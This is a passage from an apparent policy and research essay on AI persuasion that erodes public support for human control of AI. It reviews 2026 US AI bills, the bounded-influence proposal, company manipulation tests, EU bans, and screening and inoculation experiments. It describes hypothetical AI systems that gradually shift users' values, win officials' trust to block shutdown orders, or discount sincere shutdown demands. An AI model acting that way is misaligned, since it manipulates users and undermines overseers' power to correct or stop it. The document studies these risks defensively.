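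People did act, though, where the question was on the ballot. Mills reports that opponents of data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, won 40 of 41 local votes. Some of these voters may have cared about electricity bills or noise rather than who controls AI. Mills also quotes a Democratic adviser who said voters were angrier about a world that felt increasingly out of their control than about anything specific AI had done.

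The AI industry also tried to influence the elections through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how they changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans they backed lost. But Democrats won control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), so many of those Republicans might have lost anyway.

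These defeats are evidence against one step in Kulveit and colleagues' account, the claim that AI profits buy political influence. They are weaker evidence about the future the account describes, because Americans still do most of the country's work and pay most of its taxes. The campaign was also run by people using ordinary political methods, not by trusted assistants talking to their users.

### From public opinion to law

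Congress has been slower than the public. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. But the proposals have become stricter. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By early December, Congress had three serious bills on the most advanced AI, including a revised FRONTIER Act, and none would override stronger state laws.

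All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

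Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, Maloy argues that companies should show they have done the necessary preparation before their systems are widely used. None of the bills has become law, so they are evidence that some officials want limits, but not that Congress will impose them.

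The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model. The country could then stop a dangerous system quickly, but the law would also change whom an AI needs to persuade, because an AI that won the secretary's trust could prevent such an order.

### Whether a lost will could return

The rise of AI as a political issue in 2026 suggests that public concern can grow within months. If people lost their concern only because of an AI's arguments, most might regain it once the conversations stopped, since most of the measured effects fade.

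Deeper changes in values would be harder to undo, because people like Tomas see nothing to reverse. A commenter on Kokotajlo's work on persuasion tools therefore argued for treating such changes as potentially irreversible. The commenter also gave the usual reply that values will drift towards whatever is most attractive under future conditions anyway, so today's changes may not last. But if AI shapes those conditions, people's values could just as well drift further from wanting to resist.

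Recovery is more likely if the change does not reach everyone. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems stayed under human control. People in Japan could then keep the old values and show others an alternative, as long as AI systems elsewhere didn't filter out the news.

A frightening accident might also revive the will to resist. However, *What failure looks like* says that people may not respond until they get a clear warning, and that if they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. Careful safety work could then leave the public calm until a failure occurs that is too large to recover from.

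Even a public that had changed its mind would need time to act. Suppose AI takes ten months to become a political priority, Congress takes a year to pass a law, and the law takes effect 18 months later, which is the delay Hashim and colleagues report for most of the SAFE AI Act. The process would take 40 months, and the AI would have to remain possible to stop throughout. If the government already had the power to halt a model, the only delay would be the time the responsible official took to decide.

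## Limits on how AI systems may influence people

Protections against value corruption have to work while people still care about controlling AI. One kind limits what an AI system may do to its users. Developers can build such limits into a system or test it for harmful influence before release, and governments can ban some kinds of influence.

### A cap on how far an AI may shift its user

Kanwal and Tran's Constructive Alignment proposal includes a rule they call bounded influence. An AI may serve its user as well as it can, as long as its effect on the user's preferences stays within fixed limits. They measure this effect against what the same person would have come to want with a different system or very little intervention.

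Let θ_t stand for the person's preferences at step t, π for the AI's way of behaving and π₀ for the baseline. The gap between them at step t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

where E is an average over the ways events might go and d is a measure of distance. The AI must then keep to two limits:

- Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B
- Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

Suppose a woman rates the importance of human control over AI at 70 out of 100, and would stay at 70 under the baseline. If B is 12, δ_max is 4 and each step is a month, five months with an assistant could go like this:

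| What the assistant does | Monthly gaps | Total | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves her steadily | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 15 | No, breaks both limits |
| Moves her early, and the shift lasts | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 15 | No, breaks the total limit |
| Moves her early, and the shift fades | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 10 | Yes |
| Moves her suddenly at the end | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 6 | No, breaks the monthly limit |

A shift counts toward the total limit again in every month it lasts, so the limit restricts lasting changes more tightly than brief ones. This makes it suitable for protecting against value corruption.

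The monthly limit works less well. Kanwal and Tran intend it to restrict how fast preferences change, but their formula restricts only how far they are from the baseline. The woman could move 8 points in a month, from 66 to 74, without ever being more than 4 points from her baseline of 70. To limit the speed of change, the formula would have to compare each month with the one before.

The formula also compares averages, which can hide large effects. If the assistant had an even chance of moving her to 50 or to 90, her average would still be 70, so the gap would be zero.

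### Measuring the shift and choosing the baseline

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the system has to infer them from what people say and do. Asking about preferences can also change them. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the choices people would make in one fixed situation. A company could do this by randomly giving some users the assistant and others the baseline system, then asking both groups whether people should be able to shut an AI down. This would show an average shift but not which users had changed.

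How much influence is acceptable depends on the baseline to which an AI's influence is compared. Kanwal and Tran think minimal intervention may be a suitable baseline in some cases, and a human tutor may be suitable in education. A student who learns about wetlands from a good teacher may come to care about them, and a tutor baseline would let an AI have the same effect. But a company could choose a baseline that makes its product look good. If it compared each new model only with the last one, and each moved users 3 points further, ten models could move them 30 points while each stayed within a 4-point limit.

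Slow change is a problem even with an honest baseline. Suppose an assistant moves the woman's values by an eighth of a point each month. After a year they have moved 1.5 points, and the monthly gaps add up to 9.75, within the total limit of 12. If the count restarts every year from her current values, she could fall from 70 to 40 in 20 years without the assistant ever breaking a limit. Bounded influence could in principle catch this by keeping the original baseline, but over decades it would depend on a guess, because nobody can know what she would have valued after 20 years without the assistant.

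Some people want an AI to change them. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. Holding people to their past values also risks the lock-in that Tomašev and colleagues modelled. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a rational choice should give weight to a person's past, present and future values. This leaves room for growth, but giving any weight to future values also rewards an AI for making the person easier to please.

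Constructive Alignment has other limits that would not prevent this kind of change. One stops an AI from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. It would protect Ruth, who was misinformed, but not Tomas, who knew the facts. Another requires that people not regret the outcome later, and Tomas has no regrets.

### Caps and penalties

A 2022 study that simulated a recommender used a penalty instead of a cap. The penalty subtracted points from the system's score as users' tastes moved away from a safe baseline.

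Under a penalty, a system can still make a large shift if the shift earns enough reward. Suppose the penalty is 2 points of reward for each point of shift. If moving a user 10 points earns 30 extra points of reward, the system gains 10 after the penalty and will do it. A cap of 4 points would rule out that shift. But a system that gains from changing its users will tend to use everything a cap allows, while a penalty of 2 would discourage even a small shift if it earned less than 2 points of reward per point of shift. Developers could combine the two methods.

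Both methods depend on the same measurements. The simulation's designers wrote the rule for how their simulated users' tastes changed, so they could test how well their estimates worked. For real people, a developer would have to learn how tastes change from data that existing systems have already influenced.

### Training for truthfulness

Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) recommends that AI companies train models to be truthful rather than to hold a particular set of values, forbid customers to use them for persuasion, and avoid tuning them to users' approval without checking whether the answers were correct or good for those users. Companies could follow this advice without measuring anyone's values.

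Like Dai, Barnes thought it was easier to train an AI to persuade people than to inform them. She wanted to narrow this gap with better guides for the people who rate the AI's answers, and wanted companies to guarantee truthfulness in limited situations before extending the guarantees. Dai replied that the gap is widest in philosophy. Whether humans should keep control of AI is partly a moral question, so it is also easier to train an AI to persuade people about it than to inform them.

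Training for truthfulness would therefore mainly reduce deception. An assistant could talk to Tomas for ten years without saying anything false, and still mention the failures of human managers far more often than those of machines. Barnes also warned that even a careful attempt at truthfulness could lock in people's existing biases. If highly persuasive systems became widespread first, their owners could take control of deciding which systems count as truthful.

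Avoiding naive feedback does more to prevent slow value change, because it removes one reward for changing users, whether or not the system deceives them. It also requires no baseline. But companies still need a way to tell good answers from bad ones. Asking users again months later would catch advice that turned out badly, but users would then be judging the system by values it may have given them.

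### How companies test for manipulation

Gausen lists five ways to test an AI's influence, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Researchers can check whether a model refuses requests to manipulate, watch it talk to simulated users, have experts try to provoke bad behaviour, study real conversations after release, or run randomized trials with people. The first two are the most common, but they measure only the model's behaviour and can't show whether it changes people.

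xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) shows how narrow an automated test can be. Its manipulation test is a game in which one model tries to make another say a codeword without using the word itself. The first model loses if the second guesses the word or has not said it after 15 turns. Grok 4.20 won 8 percent of games, compared with 13 percent for Grok 4, and xAI concluded that the model did not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. But the target was a smaller AI model, and saying a codeword involves no change in beliefs or values.

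xAI's tests for flattery are more relevant to slow change. In one, the company gave the model pairs of conversations in which users held opposite views, for example about whether aliens exist. The model's answers differed substantially in 35 percent of the pairs, almost the same as for Grok 4. A model that adapts to each user's opinions may entrench them, though the test does not follow users to find out.

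Some companies test AI persuasion on people. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people in Britain. Most talked to a chatbot that was told to persuade them and given manipulative techniques it could use. The rest read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. The researchers measured participants' opinions before and after, and recorded whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

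The study compared the groups using odds ratios. If 30 percent of chatbot users and 20 percent of flashcard readers signed a petition, for example, the odds would be 0.30/0.70 and 0.20/0.80, a ratio of about 1.7. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures, but not detectably better than the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used manipulative techniques more often than the older model, even when it was instructed only to help someone reach a decision.

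*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies that the same company ran with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Success at influencing people in one area did not predict success in another, and the AI was least effective on health. A good result on investment decisions therefore provides little evidence about whether a model could weaken people's wish to control AI. The company was still working out how to ethically test influence on deeply held personal beliefs.

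These studies could detect deception that works within a conversation, but not a change that takes years. A year-long trial could detect slower changes, but companies now release new models several times a year, so the model tested would probably be out of date before the results arrived. Researchers could instead follow the same volunteers for years and let them use whichever models were current. They would find out whether people were changing, but could not attribute any change to a particular model.

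### What the companies have promised

Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules that September. The April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold but calls it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings over the course of its interactions with people, and if doing so would be reasonably likely to add to harm on a severe scale. The company would then have to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model to the public. It found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

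The words "over the course of interactions" could cover years of influence. But the framework treats manipulation as misuse, in which somebody uses the model to cause harm, so it fits poorly with a chatbot that changes its users because training rewarded it. The company also distinguishes harms of process, where an AI bypasses a person's reasoning, from harms of outcome, such as lost money or damage to democracy. Its threshold counts only harms of outcome, while value corruption is defined by the process, so a model could cause a great deal of it without reaching the threshold.

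The framework also lets the company consider what rival models can already do. If another company's public model is equally manipulative and less well protected, releasing one more adds less risk. That reasoning makes sense for each release, but if every company follows it, manipulative systems could become common. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, adds that the framework depends on the company's internal judgment, with little external accountability.

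OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities. The highest level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The 2025 version dropped persuasion and now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. To qualify for tracking, a capability must threaten severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Slow change in human values might be impossible to remedy, but it might not qualify as severe harm because it could happen without deaths, injuries or financial damage.

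OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework by restricting political campaigning and lobbying, investigating misuse, and relying on its Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour. Under those rules, models should not steer users towards an agenda of their own. In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that the company might now see persuasion as a wider problem for society and regulators. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI left persuasion out because it considered only mundane, reversible harms, and doubts that the harms will stay that way. This objection is strongest for changed values, which are hard to reverse.

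OpenAI has since returned harmful manipulation to its published risk categories, largely to comply with the law. The category appears in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is designed to meet European and Californian requirements. However, OpenAI describes a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation for managing its most serious risks. The company was preparing a new version of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

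Anthropic relies more on principles for its model's character. Under the constitution it published in January 2026, Claude should encourage independent thinking, offer balanced perspectives and be wary of promoting its own views. People may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, but Claude should treat any influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. These principles come closer to the definition of value corruption than a threshold based on outcomes does, because they concern how the influence works. But they don't set a level of influence at which Anthropic would have to hold a model back. In its October 2024 scaling policy, Anthropic acknowledged the danger of highly persuasive models but left it out of its commitments, saying the capability wasn't understood well enough.

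Principles also have to change what the model does. In conversations from December 2025, Claude rarely pushed users to defer to it but usually went along when they did. These conversations took place before Anthropic published the constitution, so they cannot show whether it helped. Repeating the analysis on later models would be a reasonable first test.

### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

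- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that cause such harm by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic circumstances. The preamble's explanation of this ban mentions harm that accumulates over time. Breaking either ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

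A company can violate the EU AI Act's bans on manipulative AI without intending to manipulate anyone. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines apply the bans to systems that learn manipulative techniques by exploiting human feedback, as chatbots did when researchers trained them on simulated users' ratings. A chatbot that lied about a failed booking or encouraged a vulnerable user's drug habit could therefore fall under the bans if the harm was serious enough.

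Slow value change would be much harder to prosecute. A regulator would have to identify the technique that changed Tomas, show that it impaired his judgment, and prove that he would otherwise have voted differently. The last step requires a baseline, a difficulty Kanwal and Tran also face. The regulator would also have to show significant harm, but Tomas denies suffering any. Ruth's case is easier because the AI supplied false reports, but courts might still disagree about whether losing control over a hospital system is a significant harm in itself.

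Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities responsible for enforcement, and no authority had announced a fine for manipulation by the end of that year.

Europe also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess their most advanced models for four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Assessing manipulation could catch slow influence before anyone proves harm, but only if the companies' tests last long enough to detect it.

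### Rules elsewhere

American laws mostly target narrower dangers. Since January 2026, Texas has banned AI that intentionally encourages suicide, violence or crime. California requires the largest developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks, but counts only single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. A change in values over 20 years isn't a single incident, so that law would not cover it, and neither would California's rules on AI companions for minors.

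China's internet regulator came closer to addressing gradual influence in its December 2025 draft rules on AI that imitates human personality. The draft would forbid companies from designing such systems to replace social contact, control users' psychology or make users dependent. A regulator could enforce this by examining what a company measures and rewards, without proving that any particular user had changed. But the ban would cover only effects that companies intend, so it would miss a system that changes people as a side effect.

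Burtell and Woodside warn that barring companies from using persuasive AI may shift persuasive power to governments and criminals. Because governments write and enforce the bans, a government could stop companies from shaping what citizens value and then use the same technology to make citizens less willing to limit its own AI systems.

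## Defences around the person

Company rules and bans act on the AI system, so they don't protect people from a system whose owner ignores them. Cognitive security means measures that protect people's beliefs, values and judgment when persuasive AI is already around them. Dai's objection applies to every such measure, since a defence must either tell manipulation from useful information or work without doing so.

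### Screening messages before people read them

In an exchange with Dai, Christiano described a future in which automated systems read most messages before he does. They tell him what a message is likely to make him do, and he decides whether to open it. If a manipulator's AI can predict that a message will change his behaviour for a reason he would not endorse, an equally capable AI on his side can predict it too. Depending on the attack, his AI could explain the error in a misleading claim or help him stick to his chosen policy on threats.

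Christiano did not expect screening to provide most of the protection. Strangers would also have to pay a deposit or accept legal liability before they could get his attention. Suppose a sender loses a $200 deposit for each manipulative message that defenders detect, even months later. If they detect only one in 20, each manipulative message still costs the sender $10 on average, and a million cost $10 million.

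Dai asked what such a screener would tell its user. He imagined an attack in the form of an ordinary-seeming conversation about right and wrong, perhaps lasting years, in which an AI chooses every remark to convert Christiano to some ideology. Any error in the AI's argument would be philosophical, and Christiano and his own AI might both miss it.

Dai could imagine a filter that might work, in which Christiano's AI would model what Dai would naturally say and treat anything unusual as a sign of manipulation. But if Dai honestly had a change of mind that the model did not expect, Dai's own AI might warn that telling Christiano about it would raise the risk of being blocked. People would then keep their new ideas to themselves, and moral progress would depend on what the filters let through. A bad filter could also become permanent, because anyone who proposed a better one might look like an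 attacker.

Christiano preferred to judge a message by its effects rather than by who sent it. He considered an AI that tries to serve the conclusion its user would reach after ideal reflection, and that treats what the user says now as evidence of that conclusion. Suppose the AI initially considers "yes" and "no" equally likely, and the user's current answer matches the ideal one 80 percent of the time. A "yes" then makes the AI 80 percent confident that the ideal answer is "yes". But if the AI knows that a certain message makes everyone say "yes", a "yes" from someone who has read it is no evidence, so the AI stays at 50 percent and an attacker gains nothing by sending the message.

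Discounting wishes that seem to come from manipulation protects what the AI does for its user, but not the user's values. The user has still changed, and the AI now gives less weight to what they say. Such an AI could also discount a sincere demand to switch it off if it believed that someone had manipulated the person into making it.

Christiano admitted that nobody has a definition of ideal reflection. He also worked through a harder attack, in which the attacker thinks of several things a person might naturally say and always sends the one that most favours its conclusion. If half of all natural remarks favour the conclusion and the attacker chooses from three each time, about 88 percent of the remarks it sends will be favourable. An unbiased speaker would make nine or more favourable remarks out of ten only about 1 percent of the time, so the screener would soon become suspicious.

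However, an honest person who finds the conclusion convincing would produce the same pattern. Christiano accepted that the screener might not be able to tell whether good reasons were driving a discussion toward its conclusion. He thought this could happen only when the right answer depended on something that other people knew and the user and their AI did not, or when the user had reasons to defer to a process involving other people. These cases include a lot of moral discussion, since people talk about values partly to learn from experiences they have not had themselves.

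He concluded that the problem was not especially hard in principle, but that civilization might be unable to cope with it. He also expected the most easily manipulated people to "drop out" of influencing the future for a time, and often to regain influence later through governments that still cared about their welfare. If there were many such people, a democracy could lose its majority for limits on AI even while screening protected everyone else.

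### Screeners in practice and who checks them

Two experiments in 2026 tested simple versions of this idea. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a subject they were unsure about. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about savings towards risky investments. For about half the participants, the interface warned after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then labelled each manipulative reply and, if the participant clicked, highlighted the manipulative phrase and explained the tactic.

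People without the labels moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, while people with them moved 3.3 points. The people with labels got this protection without having to argue with the chatbot. About 40 percent of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5 percent challenged the chatbot's motives.

But the researchers got the labels from the manipulating chatbot itself, by having it choose a tactic before it wrote each reply and displaying that choice in the interface. When they tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately with each other, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with them was between 0.01 and 0.11. The experiment is therefore good evidence that accurate labels protect people, and the classifier's failure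 is some of the best evidence for Dai's claim that accurate labels are hard to produce.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that slipped in flattery, favouritism towards brands and other tricks at set points. A separate AI model, which had no access to the chatbot's plans, screened each exchange. When it detected a trick, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and asked the user to think again.

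People without any help followed the chatbot's slanted suggestions 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 53.7 percent for those who saw alerts they could dismiss. Half of the first group chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 13 percent of the second. Making people write a reply to each alert seemed to help less, perhaps because it interrupted them, though the groups of 30 were too small to be sure.

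The dog also flagged honest replies. About a third of its alerts were on replies where the researchers had not planned a trick, and human coders found tricks in only 2 percent of such replies. Flattery and favouritism are easier to define than a misleading moral argument, so a screener for value corruption would probably make more mistakes. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite earlier work in which a faulty monitor steered people away from accurate content.

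Someone therefore has to check the screener. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a model that anyone can download, so that an independent group without the chatbot company's incentives could run it, perhaps eventually on the user's own device. This reduces the danger that one company controls both the chatbot and the screener, but it doesn't show how often the screener is wrong. To measure that, testers need messages they already know to be manipulative or honest, and people disagree about which are which on the hardest moral questions. Users would also come to trust a screener that was usually right, which would put it in the same position as the AI that advised Rushing's politician.

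### Warnings and training

It would be simpler to make people harder to manipulate. Psychologists have tried this since 1961, when William McGuire compared persuasion to infection. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) explains that a weakened argument prompts a person to prepare defences against stronger ones, much as a weakened virus prompts the body to make antibodies. In one field experiment, about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos that showed weakened examples of tricks such as scapegoating. A review that Smith and colleagues used to plan their study put the average effect of inoculation and advance warnings at about 0.35 to 0.43 standard deviations.

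Most of that research predates persuasive chatbots. Five trials in 2026 tested defences against AI, including the two with live alerts.

| Trial | Defence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Labels based on the chatbot's own plan | Shift of 3.3 points instead of 15.3 |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Alerts from a separate AI | 53.7% followed slanted suggestions instead of 71.7% |
| *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* | The chatbot's instructions, shown beforehand | Shift of 6.3 points instead of 12.6 |
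| *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* | A short warning beforehand | About 48% less change in opinion |
| Fan and colleagues | A 15-minute lesson on how AI models learn | 42% lower odds of being persuaded |

The short warning is the easiest of these defences to provide. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom read a few sentences saying that people can instruct AI models to persuade or manipulate. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue for had no detectable further effect. The plain AI label in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* probably failed because 98 to 99 percent of participants could already tell that they were talking to an AI. Learning that the AI may have a purpose of its own seems to protect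 people. Showing them its actual instructions relies on the honesty of whoever runs it, so the researchers want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had people act as a language model in training by predicting words, imitating sample answers and picking the replies that a reward model would prefer. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. All 274 participants then met a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, pressed them for money without giving a cause, or promoted certain hotels. The trained group had 42 percent lower odds of giving in, so if half of the comparison group gave in, about 37 percent of the trained group would have. The money was imaginary, and the true effect could be close to zero.

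Training people to recognize tricks in advance has worked less well against AI so far. In the cartoon dog experiment, two other groups studied the tricks before they started. They followed about 60 percent of the slanted suggestions, which was not clearly different from the 71.7 percent among people who had no help.

None of the five trials measured whether the protection lasted beyond the session. It may fade as people forget the warning, and people may stop noticing warnings they see every day, especially if they use an AI companion for years. The trials measured opinions and choices, so they do not show whether warnings protect people's values.

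A more basic problem is that these defences may also weaken honest persuasion. Only one of the five trials, by Fan and colleagues, compared a malicious chatbot with ones that the researchers considered ethical. Suppose 95 of every 100 conversations with an AI are honest and each does 1 unit of good, while the other five are manipulative. A warning that halves the influence of all 100 does more good than harm only if each manipulative conversation does more than 19 units of harm. The loss of a country's power over AI could easily be that bad, but by the same reasoning, blanket suspicion is a poor habit for everyday use. It would have made Ruth less likely to believe an AI that told her the truth about the hospitals.

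The evidence on whether training makes people more selective is mixed. The short warning did not detectably lower people's general trust in AI. Fan and colleagues' lesson made both the charity's chatbot and the one that had no cause to offer less successful, and they acknowledge that it seems to build general resistance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe an analysis of 33 earlier experiments in which inoculation helped people judge what to believe without making them distrust everything. They also describe five studies in which people learned to recognize emotional manipulation but became better at telling true from false only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy.

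### Second opinions and tools for reasoning

A person who cannot judge an argument could ask a second AI about it. The sceptic who debated persuasion with Dai imagined an AI that warns its user that a letter looks one-sided. The AI might add that a different letter would have convinced them of the opposite, and ask whether they still want to read this one.

Dai replied that the AI could say this about almost any letter, because bad counterarguments can be persuasive too. Reading them would expose the user to a second set of arguments no safer than the first. Friends might also stop sending their ideas if they feared the recipient's AI would answer with superhuman arguments for the other side.

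The warning could still be useful if it were specific. If someone would have agreed with whichever letter came first, their agreement is poor evidence on that question. Learning this gives them a good reason not to do anything irreversible yet, though it does not tell them which letter is right.

Second opinions work best when somebody already knows the right answer. After an AI had argued people into believing a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues gave each of them a corrective conversation with another AI. The researchers could tell that AI which way to argue because they knew which beliefs the first had planted. A voter who hears two AI systems disagree about whether humans should keep control has nobody to turn to who already knows which is right. Agreement between the systems would not be much reassurance either if both had learned from similar data.

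A correction can also come too late to matter. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that telling shoppers an AI had steered them towards a book reduced the share who kept their chosen book by only 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on how the AI had presented the book. Some may have liked the book, but people seem reluctant to undo a choice.

AI could instead help people reason without telling them what to conclude. Poonsiriwong and colleagues review research suggesting that the form of this help matters. People judged claims better when an AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it explained what was wrong. In five other studies with 731 people, explanations made people less likely to accept an AI's mistakes only when checking the explanation took less effort than doing the task themselves.

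That condition is easy to meet for a sum or a maze but hard to meet for a moral argument. Training such tools runs into the same difficulty. One proposal is to penalize an AI whenever people approve of an answer that is provably wrong, so that it becomes more accurate without becoming more persuasive. But this works only on questions that have proofs. If professional philosophers scored the AI's moral arguments instead, it would learn to make arguments that persuade philosophers.

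### Letting AI compete while people deliberate

If nobody can reliably identify manipulation, people might at least reduce the rewards for it. Christiano proposes doing this by decoupling deliberation from competition. He uses "deliberation" to mean working out what one wants, learning from others and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running campaigns and fighting wars, and it pushes people towards whatever views help them win.

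Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could stop competing while they worked out what they wanted only if they also stopped even ordinary economic growth, since growth might leave one of them stronger. Christiano proposed instead that each have an AI that earns money, defends its owner and keeps them out of the competition. Alice and Bob could then take years to decide what they want before telling their AIs how to use the gains. Christiano hoped that people would meanwhile change their values in familiar ways, by talking, refining their norms and raising new generations.

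The plan depends on AI systems that faithfully serve their owners, so it is no defence against misaligned AI. It could protect people's values if researchers had already solved alignment. Even then, Alice and Bob could manipulate each other whenever they talked.

Power could also shift while people talk through their differences. If their AI systems compete at full speed and the conversation is slow, one person may become far stronger before they reach an agreement, and will then have less reason to compromise. Christiano suggested that they could agree early on not to find out who was winning until they had settled their differences, though he called such ideas "pretty weird".

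Dai raised a deeper objection, that people may reason as well as they do only because competition punishes those who reason badly. In Dai's account, the standards of the European Enlightenment spread largely because societies that lacked them were conquered or fell behind. People also hold beliefs partly to show loyalty or intelligence, so without outside pressure their standards could drift as fashions in clothing do. Christiano agreed that competition provides a check and found the idea of removing it a bit scary. He thought careful people could replace it by looking for choices that would make them lose a real contest and asking whether they still endorsed those choices. But he feared most people would not be that careful.

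Another commenter doubted that people could stay out of the contest. In a strange enough situation, the AI would not know what its owner wanted and would have to ask. The owner would then have to think quickly and under pressure about the kind of question the plan was meant to postpone.

Christiano hoped people would put off hard moral questions until the most dangerous period was over. His greater worry was that they might instead keep arguing online and tell their AI systems not to protect them from those arguments.

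### Isolation, commitments and waiting periods

Isolation keeps out both manipulation and information, so nobody has to tell them apart. Two people, Alice and Bob, could deliberate separately for a long time, still trading but not trying to learn from each other. Christiano noted that they might then find it hard to reunite, since either could have become hostile in the meantime and neither could easily prove otherwise. They might have to share detailed records of their time apart. One commenter expected something similar to happen without any plan. Small groups of people who trust one another would still reason well, but they would be unable to pass on what they learned because nobody outside would believe them.

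One drawback of isolation is that people who have cut themselves off cannot persuade their neighbours to vote for limits on AI, which need broad support.

Advance commitments let people stay in contact but restrict what they may do. Alice and Bob could promise not to manipulate each other, preferably before either knows who will be stronger. They would need a definition of manipulation that both can enforce. Dai remarked that a sane civilization would have many people working on this definition, but that almost nobody was.

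People can also bind themselves in advance, but this can trap them. Someone who tells an AI to preserve their present wish for control over AI is protected from persuaders, but can no longer respond to good reasons to change. For that reason, Christiano was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment. Committing to a procedure is less dangerous than committing to a conclusion. For example, a country could decide now that it will give up the power to shut down an AI only after two votes held a year apart, and leave future voters free to choose either way.

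A waiting period like this relies on most persuasion fading within months, so it needs no detector. If a burst of persuasion has a 30 percent chance of winning any single vote, and the chances are independent, it has only a 9 percent chance of winning both of two votes.

The delay should apply only to decisions that people cannot take back. If new limits on AI also needed two votes, a dangerous system could run for an extra year before it was limited. A country that adopts an unnecessary limit can repeal it. A waiting period also gives auditors time to find false reports like the one that misled Ruth. It is much less effective against an assistant that repeats its argument every day between the votes, and it has no effect on Tomas, who would vote the same way both times.
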